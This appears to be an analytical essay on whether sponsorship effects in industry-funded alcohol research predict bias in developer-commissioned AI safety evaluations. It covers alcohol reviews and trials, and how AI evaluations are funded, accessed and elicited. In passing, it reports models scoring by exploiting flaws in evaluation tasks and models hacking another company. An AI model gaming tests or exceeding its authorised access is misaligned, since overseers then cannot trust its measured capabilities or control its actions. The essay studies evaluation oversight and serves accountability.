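# Do the favourable findings of industry-funded alcohol reviews predict bias in AI safety evaluations commissioned by developers?

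## The question and the terms it depends on

Health researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether light drinking protects the heart, and their conclusions differ according to who has funded their work. Golder and McCambridge (2021), in *Alcohol, cardiovascular disease and industry funding*, sorted 60 reviews by their authors' funding histories. All 14 reviews by authors with a history of alcohol-industry research money found a benefit to the heart, compared with 25 of the other 46.

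AI developers, the companies that build and release models, commission outside organisations to check whether a new model is dangerous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which developers largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Someone who knows the alcohol figures may well discount a reassuring safety evaluation on learning that a developer paid for it. The question is whether the alcohol figures justify that discount.

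### Funding, findings and bias

The 60 reviews were systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question by a stated method, with fixed search terms and rules for which studies count. They are influential because public health decisions rarely rest on a single study. Stating the method in advance limits how much reviewers' preferences can affect a review, but reviewers still choose the question and the health outcome, and word the conclusion.

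An industry tie is any financial link between an author or evaluator and the industry under study, including past grants for other work. This broad definition matters for the alcohol result because alcohol-industry organisations paid directly for only five of the 14 reviews. The other nine count because their authors had received industry-related money for different studies. Golder and McCambridge looked for research funding but not support for attending conferences. They also recorded ties only as present or absent, so one small, old grant counts the same as a career of industry support.

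In alcohol research, a favourable finding is that low intake protects health or does little harm. In an AI safety evaluation, it is that a model's risk is low, or below a set threshold. A favourable finding is not necessarily false, and the 25 reviews with no known industry funding reached the same favourable conclusion as the 14 industry-funded ones.

A sponsorship effect is an observed association between who funds a study and how favourable its findings are to the funder. Sponsorship bias is a distortion of the findings caused by the funding. A sponsorship effect can appear without any author distorting a result. For example, a company may give its grants to researchers who already believe its product is beneficial, or funded and unfunded researchers may study different diseases. Golder and McCambridge write that their study "does not provide proof of bias".

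Work can also be biased when nobody can see a fault in it. Researchers often judge studies with a risk-of-bias tool, a checklist for whether a study's methods could have distorted its result. Golder and McCambridge had no particular reason to expect such checklists to distinguish their two groups of reviews, because influence may enter earlier, when someone decides which conditions and outcomes to review.

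### The alcohol dispute

Many studies find a J-shaped curve when they plot the risk of death or heart disease against how much people drink. Abstainers have a slightly higher risk than light drinkers, and the risk climbs steeply as drinking gets heavier. Everyone in the dispute accepts that heavier drinking raises the risk, but they disagree about the apparent advantage of light drinkers over abstainers.

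The history *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* traces the controversy to 1974, when Arthur Klatsky and colleagues reported that abstainers had the highest proportion of heart attacks. In 1981 Michael Marmot and colleagues found lower mortality among moderate drinkers in a ten-year study of British civil servants. By 2000 the prevailing scientific view was that moderate drinking is protective.

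The main objection, raised in 1988 by the British physician Gerald Shaper and colleagues, is that a large proportion of abstainers are former drinkers, who are older than current drinkers and have more high blood pressure, diabetes and bronchitis. Some stopped drinking because they were ill, and the literature calls these people "sick quitters".

Suppose light drinking has no effect on the risk of death. Researchers follow 1,000 light drinkers and 1,000 people who have never drunk, and 100 people in each group die. The study also includes 250 people who gave up alcohol because of poor health, and 50 of them die. If the researchers count these former drinkers as abstainers, that group has 150 deaths among 1,250 people, or 12%, compared with 10% for the light drinkers. Light drinking would then falsely appear to cut the risk of death by a sixth.

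In 2006 Kaye Fillmore, Tim Stockwell and colleagues checked 54 studies of alcohol and death from all causes for this kind of error, including the related mistake of counting occasional drinkers as abstainers. Only studies with an error showed a significant J-shaped curve. The seven studies without these errors found no significant difference in mortality between long-term abstainers and drinkers, but a set this small could miss a real difference.

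Defenders of the protective effect had replies. Marmot's group had argued that if the abstainers were already sick at the start, their death rate should have been highest in the early years and then fallen, but this did not happen. A 2001 literature review by Kenneth Mukamal and Eric Rimm cited studies that separated lifelong abstainers from sick quitters and still found the least heart disease among moderate drinkers. Golder and McCambridge list both Mukamal and Rimm as having received alcohol-industry funding at some time, which is relevant but does not answer their argument.

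In 2021 Golder and McCambridge still described the controversy as unresolved. Without an agreed answer, researchers cannot mark each review right or wrong, which is the basic difficulty in inferring sponsorship bias from a sponsorship effect. They can compare how often industry-funded and other reviews report a benefit, but that comparison doesn't show which group is mistaken, or by how much.

### What an AI safety evaluation is

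OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test or measurement and "assessment" for the broader judgement that draws on it. Most writing on the subject uses "evaluation" for both. Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and risks.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the example of a "bottleneck" test for help with biological weapons. Experts identify the abilities that someone would need to make such a weapon, and the test measures whether the model has them, for instance through questions about laboratory procedures. Suppose a developer sets the threshold beforehand at the number of questions a trained virologist can answer (an illustration, not any company's rule). A score below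 the threshold is a favourable finding. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a favourable finding is still possible at that stage.

Scores like this depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing a capability out of the model. OpenAI cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which giving the model ten times as much computation improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore mean that the model is harmless or that the testers made too little effort to elicit the capability. Scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that one OpenAI model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, the estimate fell to about six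 hours.

Some findings are broad verdicts that aren't based on a single score. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the developer Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as low in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic was judging its own models, and the finding is favourable, though less so than the "very low" rating in February.

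### Who asks, who pays and who gets access

The usual labels for evaluators are inconsistent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the company hires it and "third-party" if not. *AI auditing* (2024) classes anyone with a contract as "internal". *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that people may call a hired contractor a "third party" even though the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight. A firm under contract to test a model could be internal, external or third-party, depending on the author. For a question about funding, it is more useful to sort evaluations by who starts them and whether the developer pays.

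| Kind of evaluation | Who starts it | Does the developer pay a fee? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer, using its own staff | It pays their salaries | Whatever the company allows its staff |
| Commissioned | The developer, which requests the work from an outside organisation | Yes | On terms the developer agrees to |
| Invited | The developer, which opens its model to an outside organisation | No | On terms the developer agrees to |
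| Unsolicited | The outside evaluator | No | Public products and documents only |

Most evaluations that developers report are internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

Commissioned and invited work are harder to separate than the table suggests. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline, so a single model launch can involve both kinds. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, which puts its work with developers under "invited", but it uses a significant amount of free tokens (credit for running the models). OpenAI counts such credit as compensation, so on a strict reading an evaluator that charges no fee can still have an industry tie.

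Even if an evaluator turns down the fee, the developer still chooses who evaluates its model and whether anyone does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with outsiders if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which should reduce some of this discretion.

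Unsolicited evaluators choose their own subjects and have no obligation to the developer. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 developer reports with 248 evaluations by outside researchers and found that the outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Reviewers of alcohol research, whether or not industry funds them, can mostly read the same published studies, but unsolicited AI evaluations differ from commissioned ones in both funding and access. A gap between their findings would therefore not show which difference was responsible.

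In a newer arrangement, an embedded evaluator has access similar to an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents, but the question of payment remains open. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first case to March 2026, when METR assessed a developer's internal systems. That summer, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to investigate an incident in which its models had hacked another company.

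Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove material from an evaluator's published report. Reformers have proposed a pooled fund, in which a separate body collects money from all the assessed companies and pays the assessors. They have also proposed independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria.

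### What a prediction would need

To get from the alcohol reviews to an expectation about AI, three things have to hold.

The alcohol reviews can predict bias in AI safety evaluations only if the association between industry funding and favourable findings is real. A striking count in one set of reviews could be partly due to chance or to how the researchers defined their categories, and Golder and McCambridge cite two earlier studies, one of them by the alcohol industry, that found little or no link between funding and results. Evidence from other industries is also relevant, because a pattern found in several fields is harder to attribute to the peculiarities of one.

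A favourable conclusion counts as bias here only if the funding caused the researcher to reach it. If companies merely find and support researchers who already agree with them, withdrawing the money would not change any researcher's conclusion, although fewer such studies might get done. Counting published conclusions cannot distinguish these cases, but records of what funders and researchers did can help, as can experiments that randomly assign people to different funders.

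The alcohol reviews can predict bias in AI evaluations only if the same causes operate in both. In nine of the 14 alcohol reviews, the industry had not paid for the review itself, so a funder's contractual control over the text is unlikely to explain their findings. The reviewers might have hoped for future grants or felt loyal to past funders, or the funders might have chosen sympathetic researchers. Each cause would affect different AI evaluations. Control over the text would matter wherever a developer has the right to redact it, whether or not the developer pays a fee. Hope of future work could affect an unpaid evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model. If the fee itself causes bias, evaluators who are invited but not paid should reach harsher findings than commissioned evaluators with the same access to the same model.

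## Alcohol studies and reviews sorted by who funded them

Five studies have sorted alcohol research by its funding or traced where the industry's money went. Some cover primary studies, which follow drinkers and abstainers and record who falls ill. Others cover reviews that combine primary studies, or commentary on both. Findings differ widely between industry-linked reviews and other reviews, but among primary studies the difference is clear only for stroke.

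Jim McCambridge or Su Golder, who both regard the alcohol industry's influence on science as a threat to public health, worked on four of the five papers that sort alcohol research by funder. Most of the people who wrote the fifth came from an institute that Dutch brewers finance. The researchers therefore had commitments of their own, although McCambridge's first paper on the subject mostly found no effect of funding, despite his suspicions of the industry.

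### The 60 reviews, network by network

Critics of the industry might read industry-funded papers uncharitably, so Golder and McCambridge each judged whether the 60 reviews concluded that low doses of alcohol protect the heart or circulation, and McCambridge did this without seeing the authors, journal or funding. They agreed on 57 reviews, and none of the other three had industry funding. All 14 reviews with a history of industry funding reached the favourable conclusion, compared with 25 of the other 46. They calculated that a difference at least this large would occur about once in 500 times if funding history had no bearing on conclusions.

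That calculation treats the 60 reviews as 60 separate results, but the same people wrote many of them. Golder and McCambridge also grouped the reviews into 31 networks, each a set of authors who had written a review together or were linked through shared co-authors.

| Author network | Industry funding history | Reviews | Found a benefit | Found none | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 2 (Italy, Finland, Poland) | Yes | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
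| Network 3 (US, Canada, France, Netherlands) | Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three networks with one review each | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **All with a funding history** | | **14** | **14** | **0** | **0** |
| Network 1 (Canada, Germany and others) | None known | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Network 4 (Sweden) | None known | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 5 (England, Scotland, France) | None known | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Networks 6, 7 and 9 (two reviews each) | None known | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
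| Network 8 (China) | None known | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nineteen networks with one review each | None known | 19 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| **All with no known funding history** | | **46** | **25** | **19** | **2** |

Eleven of the 14 industry-linked reviews come from two co-author networks. People who write together tend to share data, methods and opinions, so a group that has found a benefit once will probably find it again, whoever is paying. The 14 reviews are therefore closer to five independent results than to 14, counting each network once and adding the other three reviews.

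In a rough recount, each network counts once and is favourable if most of its reviews found a benefit. All five industry-linked networks are favourable, compared with 15 of the other 26. If funding were irrelevant, five networks drawn at random from the 31 would all be favourable about 9% of the time. Three of the networks without industry links split evenly, and counting those as favourable too raises the figure to about 20%. The same calculation on individual reviews gives about 0.1%. Counting by network is too strict, since it gives a network with 12 reviews the same weight as a network with one, so the right figure lies somewhere between the network and review figures. Even so, the result is much less surprising than 14 out of 14 suggests.

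The comparison group has a similar weakness. Eight of the 19 reviews that found no benefit came from network 1, the group around the epidemiologists Rehm and Roerecke. Excluding that group raises the share of unfunded reviews that found a benefit from 54% to 62% (21 of 34).

The ties were often loose, too, as the industry paid directly for only five of the 14 reviews. Some industry-linked reviews had authors with no known industry funding, such as Bagnardi, who wrote three of the reviews in network 2. Golder and McCambridge did not study how recent the funding was, so their count does not establish whether an author received a grant before or after coming to believe in a benefit.

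The industry-linked reviews also tended to study broader outcomes. Thirteen of the 14 (93%) covered cardiovascular disease or coronary heart disease as a whole, compared with 19 of the other 46 reviews (41%). The remaining 27 covered narrower conditions such as high blood pressure, stroke or atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Drinking makes atrial fibrillation more likely, so a competent review of it should find no protective effect, whoever funds it.

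This difference could account for almost the whole gap or none of it. If all 19 broad reviews without industry money found a benefit, they would match the funded broad reviews, where 13 out of 13 did. The overall gap would then exist only because unfunded authors also wrote 27 narrower reviews, of which six found a benefit. The published totals permit this, but they equally permit unfunded authors to have found a benefit just as often for narrow conditions as for broad ones, in which case the choice of outcome explains none of the gap.

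Even if the choice of outcome did explain the gap, funders could still have shaped the literature by influencing which questions researchers asked, without changing any of the answers. A company that wants good news about alcohol has reason to support work on coronary heart disease and not on atrial fibrillation. Golder and McCambridge say that the reasons for choosing broad outcomes are beyond the scope of their study, but they suggest one innocent explanation, that good studies of broad outcomes may appeal more to general medical journals. Those journals did publish 43% of the industry-linked reviews and 13% of the others. Other researchers also cited the industry-linked reviews more often, about 21 times a year compared with nine.

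Publication date does not explain why industry-linked reviews were more likely to find a benefit from drinking. They are older, and *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* recounts that critics only shook the consensus in favour of a benefit in the early 2000s, so their findings could have reflected the prevailing view. But if date explained the difference, the gap between industry-linked and other reviews would be narrower among the older ones, and it is wider. Golder and McCambridge's running totals show that up to 2010, all nine industry-linked reviews had found a benefit, compared with only four of the 11 others. After 2010 the others became more favourable, with 21 out of 35 finding a benefit. These numbers are small, and at least two of the early reviews without industry funding dealt with blood pressure or stroke, so the choice of disease may again contribute to the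 gap.

Golder and McCambridge write that their data "strongly refutes the industry claim" that funding has no association with results. But they do not claim to have proved bias, and they add that closer study of the reviews "may yield explanations for observed findings other than to do with industry funding".

Reviews without industry funding found a benefit 54% of the time. At that rate, seven or eight of the 14 industry-funded reviews would have reached favourable conclusions without the funding. Even if funding caused the entire gap, it changed six or seven of the 14 conclusions.

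### Primary studies: a difference for stroke

If industry funding biases results towards finding a benefit from alcohol, the bias might appear in the primary studies that reviewers draw on. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014) ran the first quantitative test of this in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol*. They took 84 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, from a 2011 systematic review by another team and graded each study by how much concern its funding raised.

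McCambridge and Hartwell rated a study as high concern if the industry had paid for it, or if an author had industry money not declared in the paper. They rated it as moderate concern if an author had declared industry money for anything else at any time, such as travel, or if an author's institution had ever taken such money for health research. They put everything else under "no concern", including papers that gave no funding information. They also wrote to the papers' authors, and 64 of the 80 they could reach replied.

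They then pooled the relative risks (the risk among drinkers divided by the risk among non-drinkers, so a value below 1 suggests protection). They found no sign that funding mattered for four outcomes: new coronary heart disease, death from coronary heart disease, death from cardiovascular disease, and death from any cause. They found a clear difference for new strokes. The ten studies with no funding concern gave a relative risk of 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.17), while the eight with some concern gave 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94), a 12% lower risk for drinkers. Deaths from stroke showed a similar pattern, but only two studies with funding concerns had measured them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

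The stroke result is unlikely to be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.002, and testing six outcomes gives only about a 1% chance of at least one result that extreme by luck. But something other than funding could explain the difference. If industry money biased the results, the studies with the closest industry ties should differ most from the unfunded ones. Instead, the two studies of high concern gave a relative risk of 0.92, which is closer to the unfunded studies than the 0.86 from studies of moderate concern. With only two studies in the high-concern group, this is weak evidence against a funding effect.

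The type of stroke could also matter. Earlier research found that the risk of bleeding strokes rises steadily with drinking, while the risk of strokes from blocked vessels follows a J-shaped curve. If the funded studies happened to include more blocked-vessel strokes, drinking would look more protective in them, but McCambridge and Hartwell could not check this. They also noticed that studies with funding concerns tended to be larger, and larger studies are often less biased.

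The outcomes that showed no difference bear more directly on the 14 reviews, all but one of which dealt with coronary heart disease or cardiovascular disease in general. In the cohort studies, findings on those outcomes did not vary with funding, so the apparent heart benefit also shows up in studies with no industry involvement. The benefit could be real, or it could result from sick quitters among the abstainers.

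The 84 studies came from a 2011 review co-written by Kenneth Mukamal, who has himself had alcohol-industry funding. Sorting the studies by funding would not reveal whether the reviewers had leaned towards favourable ones when choosing what to include.

### How much a null result from 21 studies can bear

In the broadest test, the link between moderate drinking and health did not appear to depend on who funded the study for any of 14 outcomes, including death from any cause, several cancers, dementia and type 2 diabetes. *Exploring the Influence of Alcohol Industry Funding in Observational Studies* (Vos, van Soest and colleagues, 2020) examined the 386 observational studies behind the pooled analyses that several countries' drinking guidelines rely on. The alcohol industry had funded 21 of them (5.4%), 309 had other funders, and the funding of the remaining 56 was unknown.

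Most of the authors worked for the Dutch Beer Institute. The paper's funding line, reproduced in Food Politics' *Industry-funded study of the week*, states that they received no funding for the study. Resource's *Research funded by the alcohol producing industry does not show different results* (2020) reports that the institute funded the research and that Dutch brewers finance the institute. Annick van Soest, one of the authors, told Resource that this might not look independent. She said the team had worked closely with a professor of human nutrition for that reason, and had published an appendix of nearly 100 pages so others could repeat the analysis.

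That openness makes the analysis easier to check, and nothing suggests that the calculations are wrong. But the paper's funding statement shows a problem for this whole line of research. Anyone who sorted papers by funding statements alone would classify this study of alcohol funding as not industry-funded, even though it came from a brewers' institute.

The larger problem is that the 21 funded studies cover 14 outcomes, which leaves only one or two for each. McCambridge and Hartwell's stroke data show how imprecise a result from so few studies can be. Their two high-concern studies together had a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.05, which is consistent with anything from a 21% reduction in risk to a 5% increase.

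Suppose another disease has two industry-funded studies of the same precision, and researchers know the risk in the unfunded studies exactly. If industry funding lowers the reported risk by 10%, a standard test will miss the difference about seven times in ten. The distortion would have to be around 18%, the size of the stroke gap, for the test to detect it four times in five. A bias large enough to turn a finding of no effect into a modest benefit could therefore easily go unnoticed. Pooling the evidence across all 14 outcomes would help only if funding pushed the results in the same direction each time.

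Vos and colleagues also compared studies by funding source, a narrower measure than whether the authors had industry ties. Only 71 of the 386 papers included any statement about conflicts of interest, and two of those disclosed one involving the alcohol industry. A publicly funded study would count as free of industry funding even if its author had received brewers' grants for years. Misclassifying studies in this way makes the two groups more alike and can hide a real difference between them.

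Golder and McCambridge's 2024 follow-up covers the 713 primary studies in their 60 reviews. About 8% of the papers declared industry funding, but 11 of the 19 authors with more than ten papers each had declared alcohol-industry money at some point. Much of it was modest, and some of it was long past. A comparison of papers by funding will therefore hardly reflect how common industry money is among the leading authors.

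The industry drew too strong a conclusion from the null result. In *spiritsNEWS May 2020* (2020), spiritsEUROPE, the European spirits producers' association, told its members that research should be judged by its scientific standards rather than its funding source. It added that where results did differ, the studies without industry money tended to be more favourable to moderate drinking. With one or two industry-funded studies per outcome, some differences in each direction are to be expected, and they are weak evidence of bias either way. Van Soest called the work a first exploration and pointed out that it left out intervention studies, in which researchers assign people what to drink.

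### Why reviews may differ where primary studies do not

In their 2024 paper, Golder and McCambridge examined whether industry funding of primary studies followed co-authorship networks, as it had for reviews. The 713 studies had 2,832 authors in 229 networks, one of which contained 43% of all the authors. Industry funding was spread across the networks rather than concentrated in a few. Harvard researchers who were in an industry-linked cluster for reviews were in the same huge network as Rehm for primary studies, although Rehm had no identified industry funding. Golder and McCambridge conclude that there was "no straightforward relationship" between funding and the networks. They did not compare the results of funded and unfunded studies, so whether funding changed any findings remains unknown.

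They suggest that industry influence may be stronger in reviews because reviews matter more to policy. Another, simpler reason to expect a difference is that a review leaves more to its authors' judgement.

Researchers running a cohort study choose which other habits to adjust for, whom to count as an abstainer and which results to write up, but the people they followed and the number who had heart attacks are fixed. Researchers writing a review choose the disease, which studies qualify and how to combine them. They then decide whether mixed results amount to evidence of protection.

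The choice of which studies to include can by itself determine a review's conclusion. Kaye Fillmore, Tim Stockwell and colleagues checked 54 studies for misclassified abstainers and found seven without the error. A reviewer who includes all 54 will probably report that light drinkers live longer, while one who includes only those seven will report no significant benefit. Both can state their rules in advance, follow them exactly and pass a checklist for sound methods, because they disagree about which rule is right.

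The choice of question can suit a sponsor just as well. Golder and McCambridge mention a 2022 review by Ramón Estruch and Henk Hendriks, funded by the spirits producer Diageo, which found that beer, wine and spirits are equivalent for health when people drink moderately. The finding may well be correct, but a spirits company would especially want that question answered this way, because wine is commonly believed to be the healthier drink.

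Part of the contrast between reviews and primary studies may, however, come from differences in what was measured. McCambridge and Hartwell, and later Vos and colleagues, compared the relative risks that each study reported. In the 2021 paper, Golder and McCambridge compared conclusions, sorting each one into benefit, no benefit or inconclusive. Sorting can magnify small differences. If a 6% lower risk is classed as protective in one review and a 4% lower risk as no effect in another, the two reviews go into different categories. No one has yet pooled the relative risks from the 60 reviews by funding history, or coded the conclusions of the 386 observational studies. It therefore remains unclear whether industry money matters more in reviews than in primary studies, or whether it affects conclusions more than risk estimates.

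### Studies that an industry-linked forum chose to discuss

The most recent of the five studies starts from critiques of new papers on alcohol and health, published by the International Scientific Forum on Alcohol Research (ISFAR). ISFAR describes its members as invited specialists committed to balanced analysis, according to the University of Victoria's *Forum with alcohol industry ties shows significant bias in reviews*, while Stockwell says that they have continuing connections with the alcohol industry. When spiritsEUROPE reported the Dutch null result, it referred readers to an ISFAR article for further comment.

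In *The International Scientific Forum on Alcohol Research (ISFAR) critiques of alcohol research*, Clay, Stockwell, Golder and five co-authors (2025) analysed 268 ISFAR critiques. They coded what each critiqued study had reported and whether ISFAR's verdict was positive or negative. Studies that reported health benefits had 6.5 times the odds of a positive verdict. To test whether ISFAR was favouring better research, they used two standard tools to assess the quality of 36 systematic reviews and pooled analyses, 24 that ISFAR had favoured and 12 that it had criticised. They found no association between verdict and quality, and the data were about six times more probable if there was no link than if there was one.

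This is good evidence that ISFAR's judgements depend on the direction of a finding. But it concerns people who comment on research, who have even more freedom than reviewers because they don't have to search for all the evidence or state a method.

Clay and colleagues also checked whether the underlying studies' authors had ever received industry money. Studies with industry ties had higher odds of minimising alcohol's harms (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.04 to 3.50). If 30% of the studies without ties minimised harms, an odds ratio of 1.90 would put the figure for studies with ties at about 45%, and the interval runs from 31%, practically no difference, to 60%. Studies with an ISFAR member among their authors also had higher odds of reporting a J-shaped curve (odds ratio 2.52), but the interval starts at exactly 1.00, which means no difference.

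The result is weaker still because ISFAR chose these studies for its own purpose. If a forum tends to praise reassuring papers by its friends and attack alarming papers by strangers, the papers on its website will show a link between industry ties and reassuring findings, even if no such link exists in alcohol research as a whole. The odds ratio of 1.90 describes only the papers that ISFAR thought worth discussing. It points in the same direction as the 60 reviews but adds little to them as an estimate of the effect of funding.

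### Where the question of light drinking stood in 2026

All these comparisons would be easier to interpret if researchers knew the true effect of light drinking. The largest recent attempt to estimate it is *Health effects associated with alcohol consumption*, published in *Nature Health* in June 2026 by Xiaochen Dai, Emmanuela Gakidou and colleagues at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. It combined 843 cohort and case-control studies of 20 health outcomes. (A case-control study compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who do not.) Its cautious method reports the smallest effect that the data plausibly support and rates the strength of the evidence from zero to five stars.

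IHME's *New global analysis confirms alcohol’s complex relationship with health* (2026) reports that risk rose with drinking for all ten cancers in the analysis, and that for seven of them it was already higher below one standard drink a day. Heavy drinking was associated with higher risk for all 20 outcomes. At low to moderate intake, the team found small reductions in risk for type 2 diabetes (at least 4.5%) and for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias (at least 6.4%), but an increase of at least 6% for atrial fibrillation.

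Evidence of lower risk at low intake was inconsistent for coronary heart disease and stroke, the conditions at the centre of the funding dispute. The most cautious analysis available, which covered 843 studies, therefore neither confirms the protective effect nor rules it out. Its acknowledged limitations are that in observational studies the effects of other differences between people can be mistaken for effects of alcohol, and that participants reported their own drinking. It also left out genetic studies.

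That last omission matters because genetic studies have produced different results. Mendelian randomisation compares people whose inherited gene variants make them drink more or less. Inheritance of these variants is largely random, so the groups should be alike in other respects, and sick quitters should not distort the comparison. *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages*, a 2026 paper, reports that such studies have found no health benefit, and some increased risk even at low doses, in conflict with dozens of observational studies. The paper calls for large randomised trials to settle the matter. No large trial has yet comprehensively measured outcomes such as heart attacks and deaths, and US officials cancelled one attempt, which the alcohol industry had largely funded.

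Another review, published in *Addiction* in May 2026, took genetic evidence into account and concluded that alcohol's harms outweigh any potential benefits, according to co-author Carr, who is quoted in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Alcohol is the root of 62 diseases*. The only other author it names is Rehm, whose network produced eight of the 19 reviews that found no heart benefit. Alcohol could still have a small benefit for the heart even if it is harmful overall. The Medical Republic's *More than 60 diseases linked to alcohol in landmark review* quotes the review as saying that many alcohol studies are "still plagued by the same problems that were pointed out 20 years ago".

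The gap between the 14 industry-linked reviews and the other 46 therefore can't be measured against a known correct answer. If light drinking slightly lowers the risk of coronary heart disease and slightly raises the risk of atrial fibrillation, an industry-linked review that reports a benefit for the first and an unfunded review that reports none for the second are both correct. The two groups could then differ widely without any review being wrong. If the heart benefit instead appears only because people who quit drinking when they fell ill are counted as non-drinkers, all 14 industry-linked reviews are wrong, but so are 25 of the others, and whatever misled those 25 could also have misled the 14.

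## Case records from alcohol research: a cancelled trial and two US government reviews

For one alcohol study, much of the correspondence between funders and researchers is public. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial, a $100 million experiment on daily drinking, and published emails from its planning in 2013 to 2015. Two later publicly funded reviews of alcohol and health are less well documented, but their records cover stages that the trial never reached.

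### How the MACH trial found its funders

The trial's planners wanted to settle the argument about sick quitters by randomly assigning people to drink or abstain. They worked with the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the part of NIH that funds alcohol research. NIAAA could not afford such a trial alone.

*Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) uses the published emails to trace contacts between the researchers and the industry. Two university scientists made the first approach in 2013, when they contacted the spirits producer Diageo. Diageo brought in two trade associations, and an industry body, the International Center for Alcohol Policies, then gathered questions and scientific comments from other producers.

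NIAAA staff courted the same companies. In June 2013 they drafted what they called a business plan. According to *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, the plan gave the institute sole control of the design, the choice of lead researcher, the analysis and the publications. It also proposed crediting all the money to NIH grants, wherever it came from. That month a staff member warned colleagues by email that a senior official due at a meeting did not know about the possible funding source, and that they should keep it that way for now. The New York Times reporter Roni Caryn Rabin quotes the email in *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*.

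The companies wanted NIAAA at the centre of the study because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018) reports that officials told executives the trial could supply the evidence needed to recommend alcohol "as part of a healthy diet".

The money went through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that collects private donations for the agency's research. The foundation raised $67.7 million, and NIAAA expected to add $20 million over ten years, according to Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018). The corporate donors were Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. NIAAA's director said in 2017 that donors to the foundation had no leverage over the study or input into it. NIH (2018) reported that neither of its two reviews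 had found a problem with the foundation's formal agreement. But the companies had questioned the researchers about the trial before pledging any money.

NIAAA also favoured particular scientists. Two or three researchers who later led the trial advised the staff writing the funding announcement, which the institute never presented at an open council session. In 2016 NIAAA chose Kenneth Mukamal as lead investigator, whose 2001 review with Eric Rimm had defended the protective effect.

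### What the trial could detect

The trial was meant to recruit 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease and follow them for about six years. Some would have one drink a day and the others none. The main outcomes were cardiovascular disease, diabetes and death from any cause. Drinking can also cause cancer and heart failure, but cancer was not a main outcome, and the combined measure of heart disease left out heart failure. NIH's investigators concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

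The trial could have revealed little about breast cancer. If half the participants were women, divided equally between the two groups, and 2% of the abstaining women developed breast cancer within six years, there would be 39 cases among 1,950 abstaining women. If a daily drink raised the risk by 10%, there would be 43 cases among the drinkers, and a difference of four often occurs by chance. A trial would need more than 160,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase that small.

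No affordable trial could have detected a small rise in breast cancer, so the cancelled trial's omission of the disease is not in itself a sign of industry influence. The European Research Council, a public funder, is now paying for a Spanish trial described in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*. It will follow just over 10,000 drinkers for four years, so it has no better chance than the cancelled trial of detecting a small rise in cancer.

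The planners' statements to different audiences are more damaging. Rabin reports that in February 2015 Mukamal and NIAAA staff edited an email to an industry group so that it described one important finding as "showing that moderate drinking is safe". In 2016 the planners acknowledged to grant reviewers that the trial was "not powered to identify negative health effects". The trial therefore could not have shown that moderate drinking is safe.

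The choice of participants is harder to judge. On a call in December 2014, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish even if the results were negative or mixed. Mukamal said yes, and added that they were not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer. That exclusion had a good ethical reason, since researchers should not ask a woman at high risk to drink every day. But it also made an unwelcome result less likely, and Mukamal mentioned it when asked about unwelcome results. Someone who read only the trial's protocol would see the ethical reason and have no cause to suspect another.

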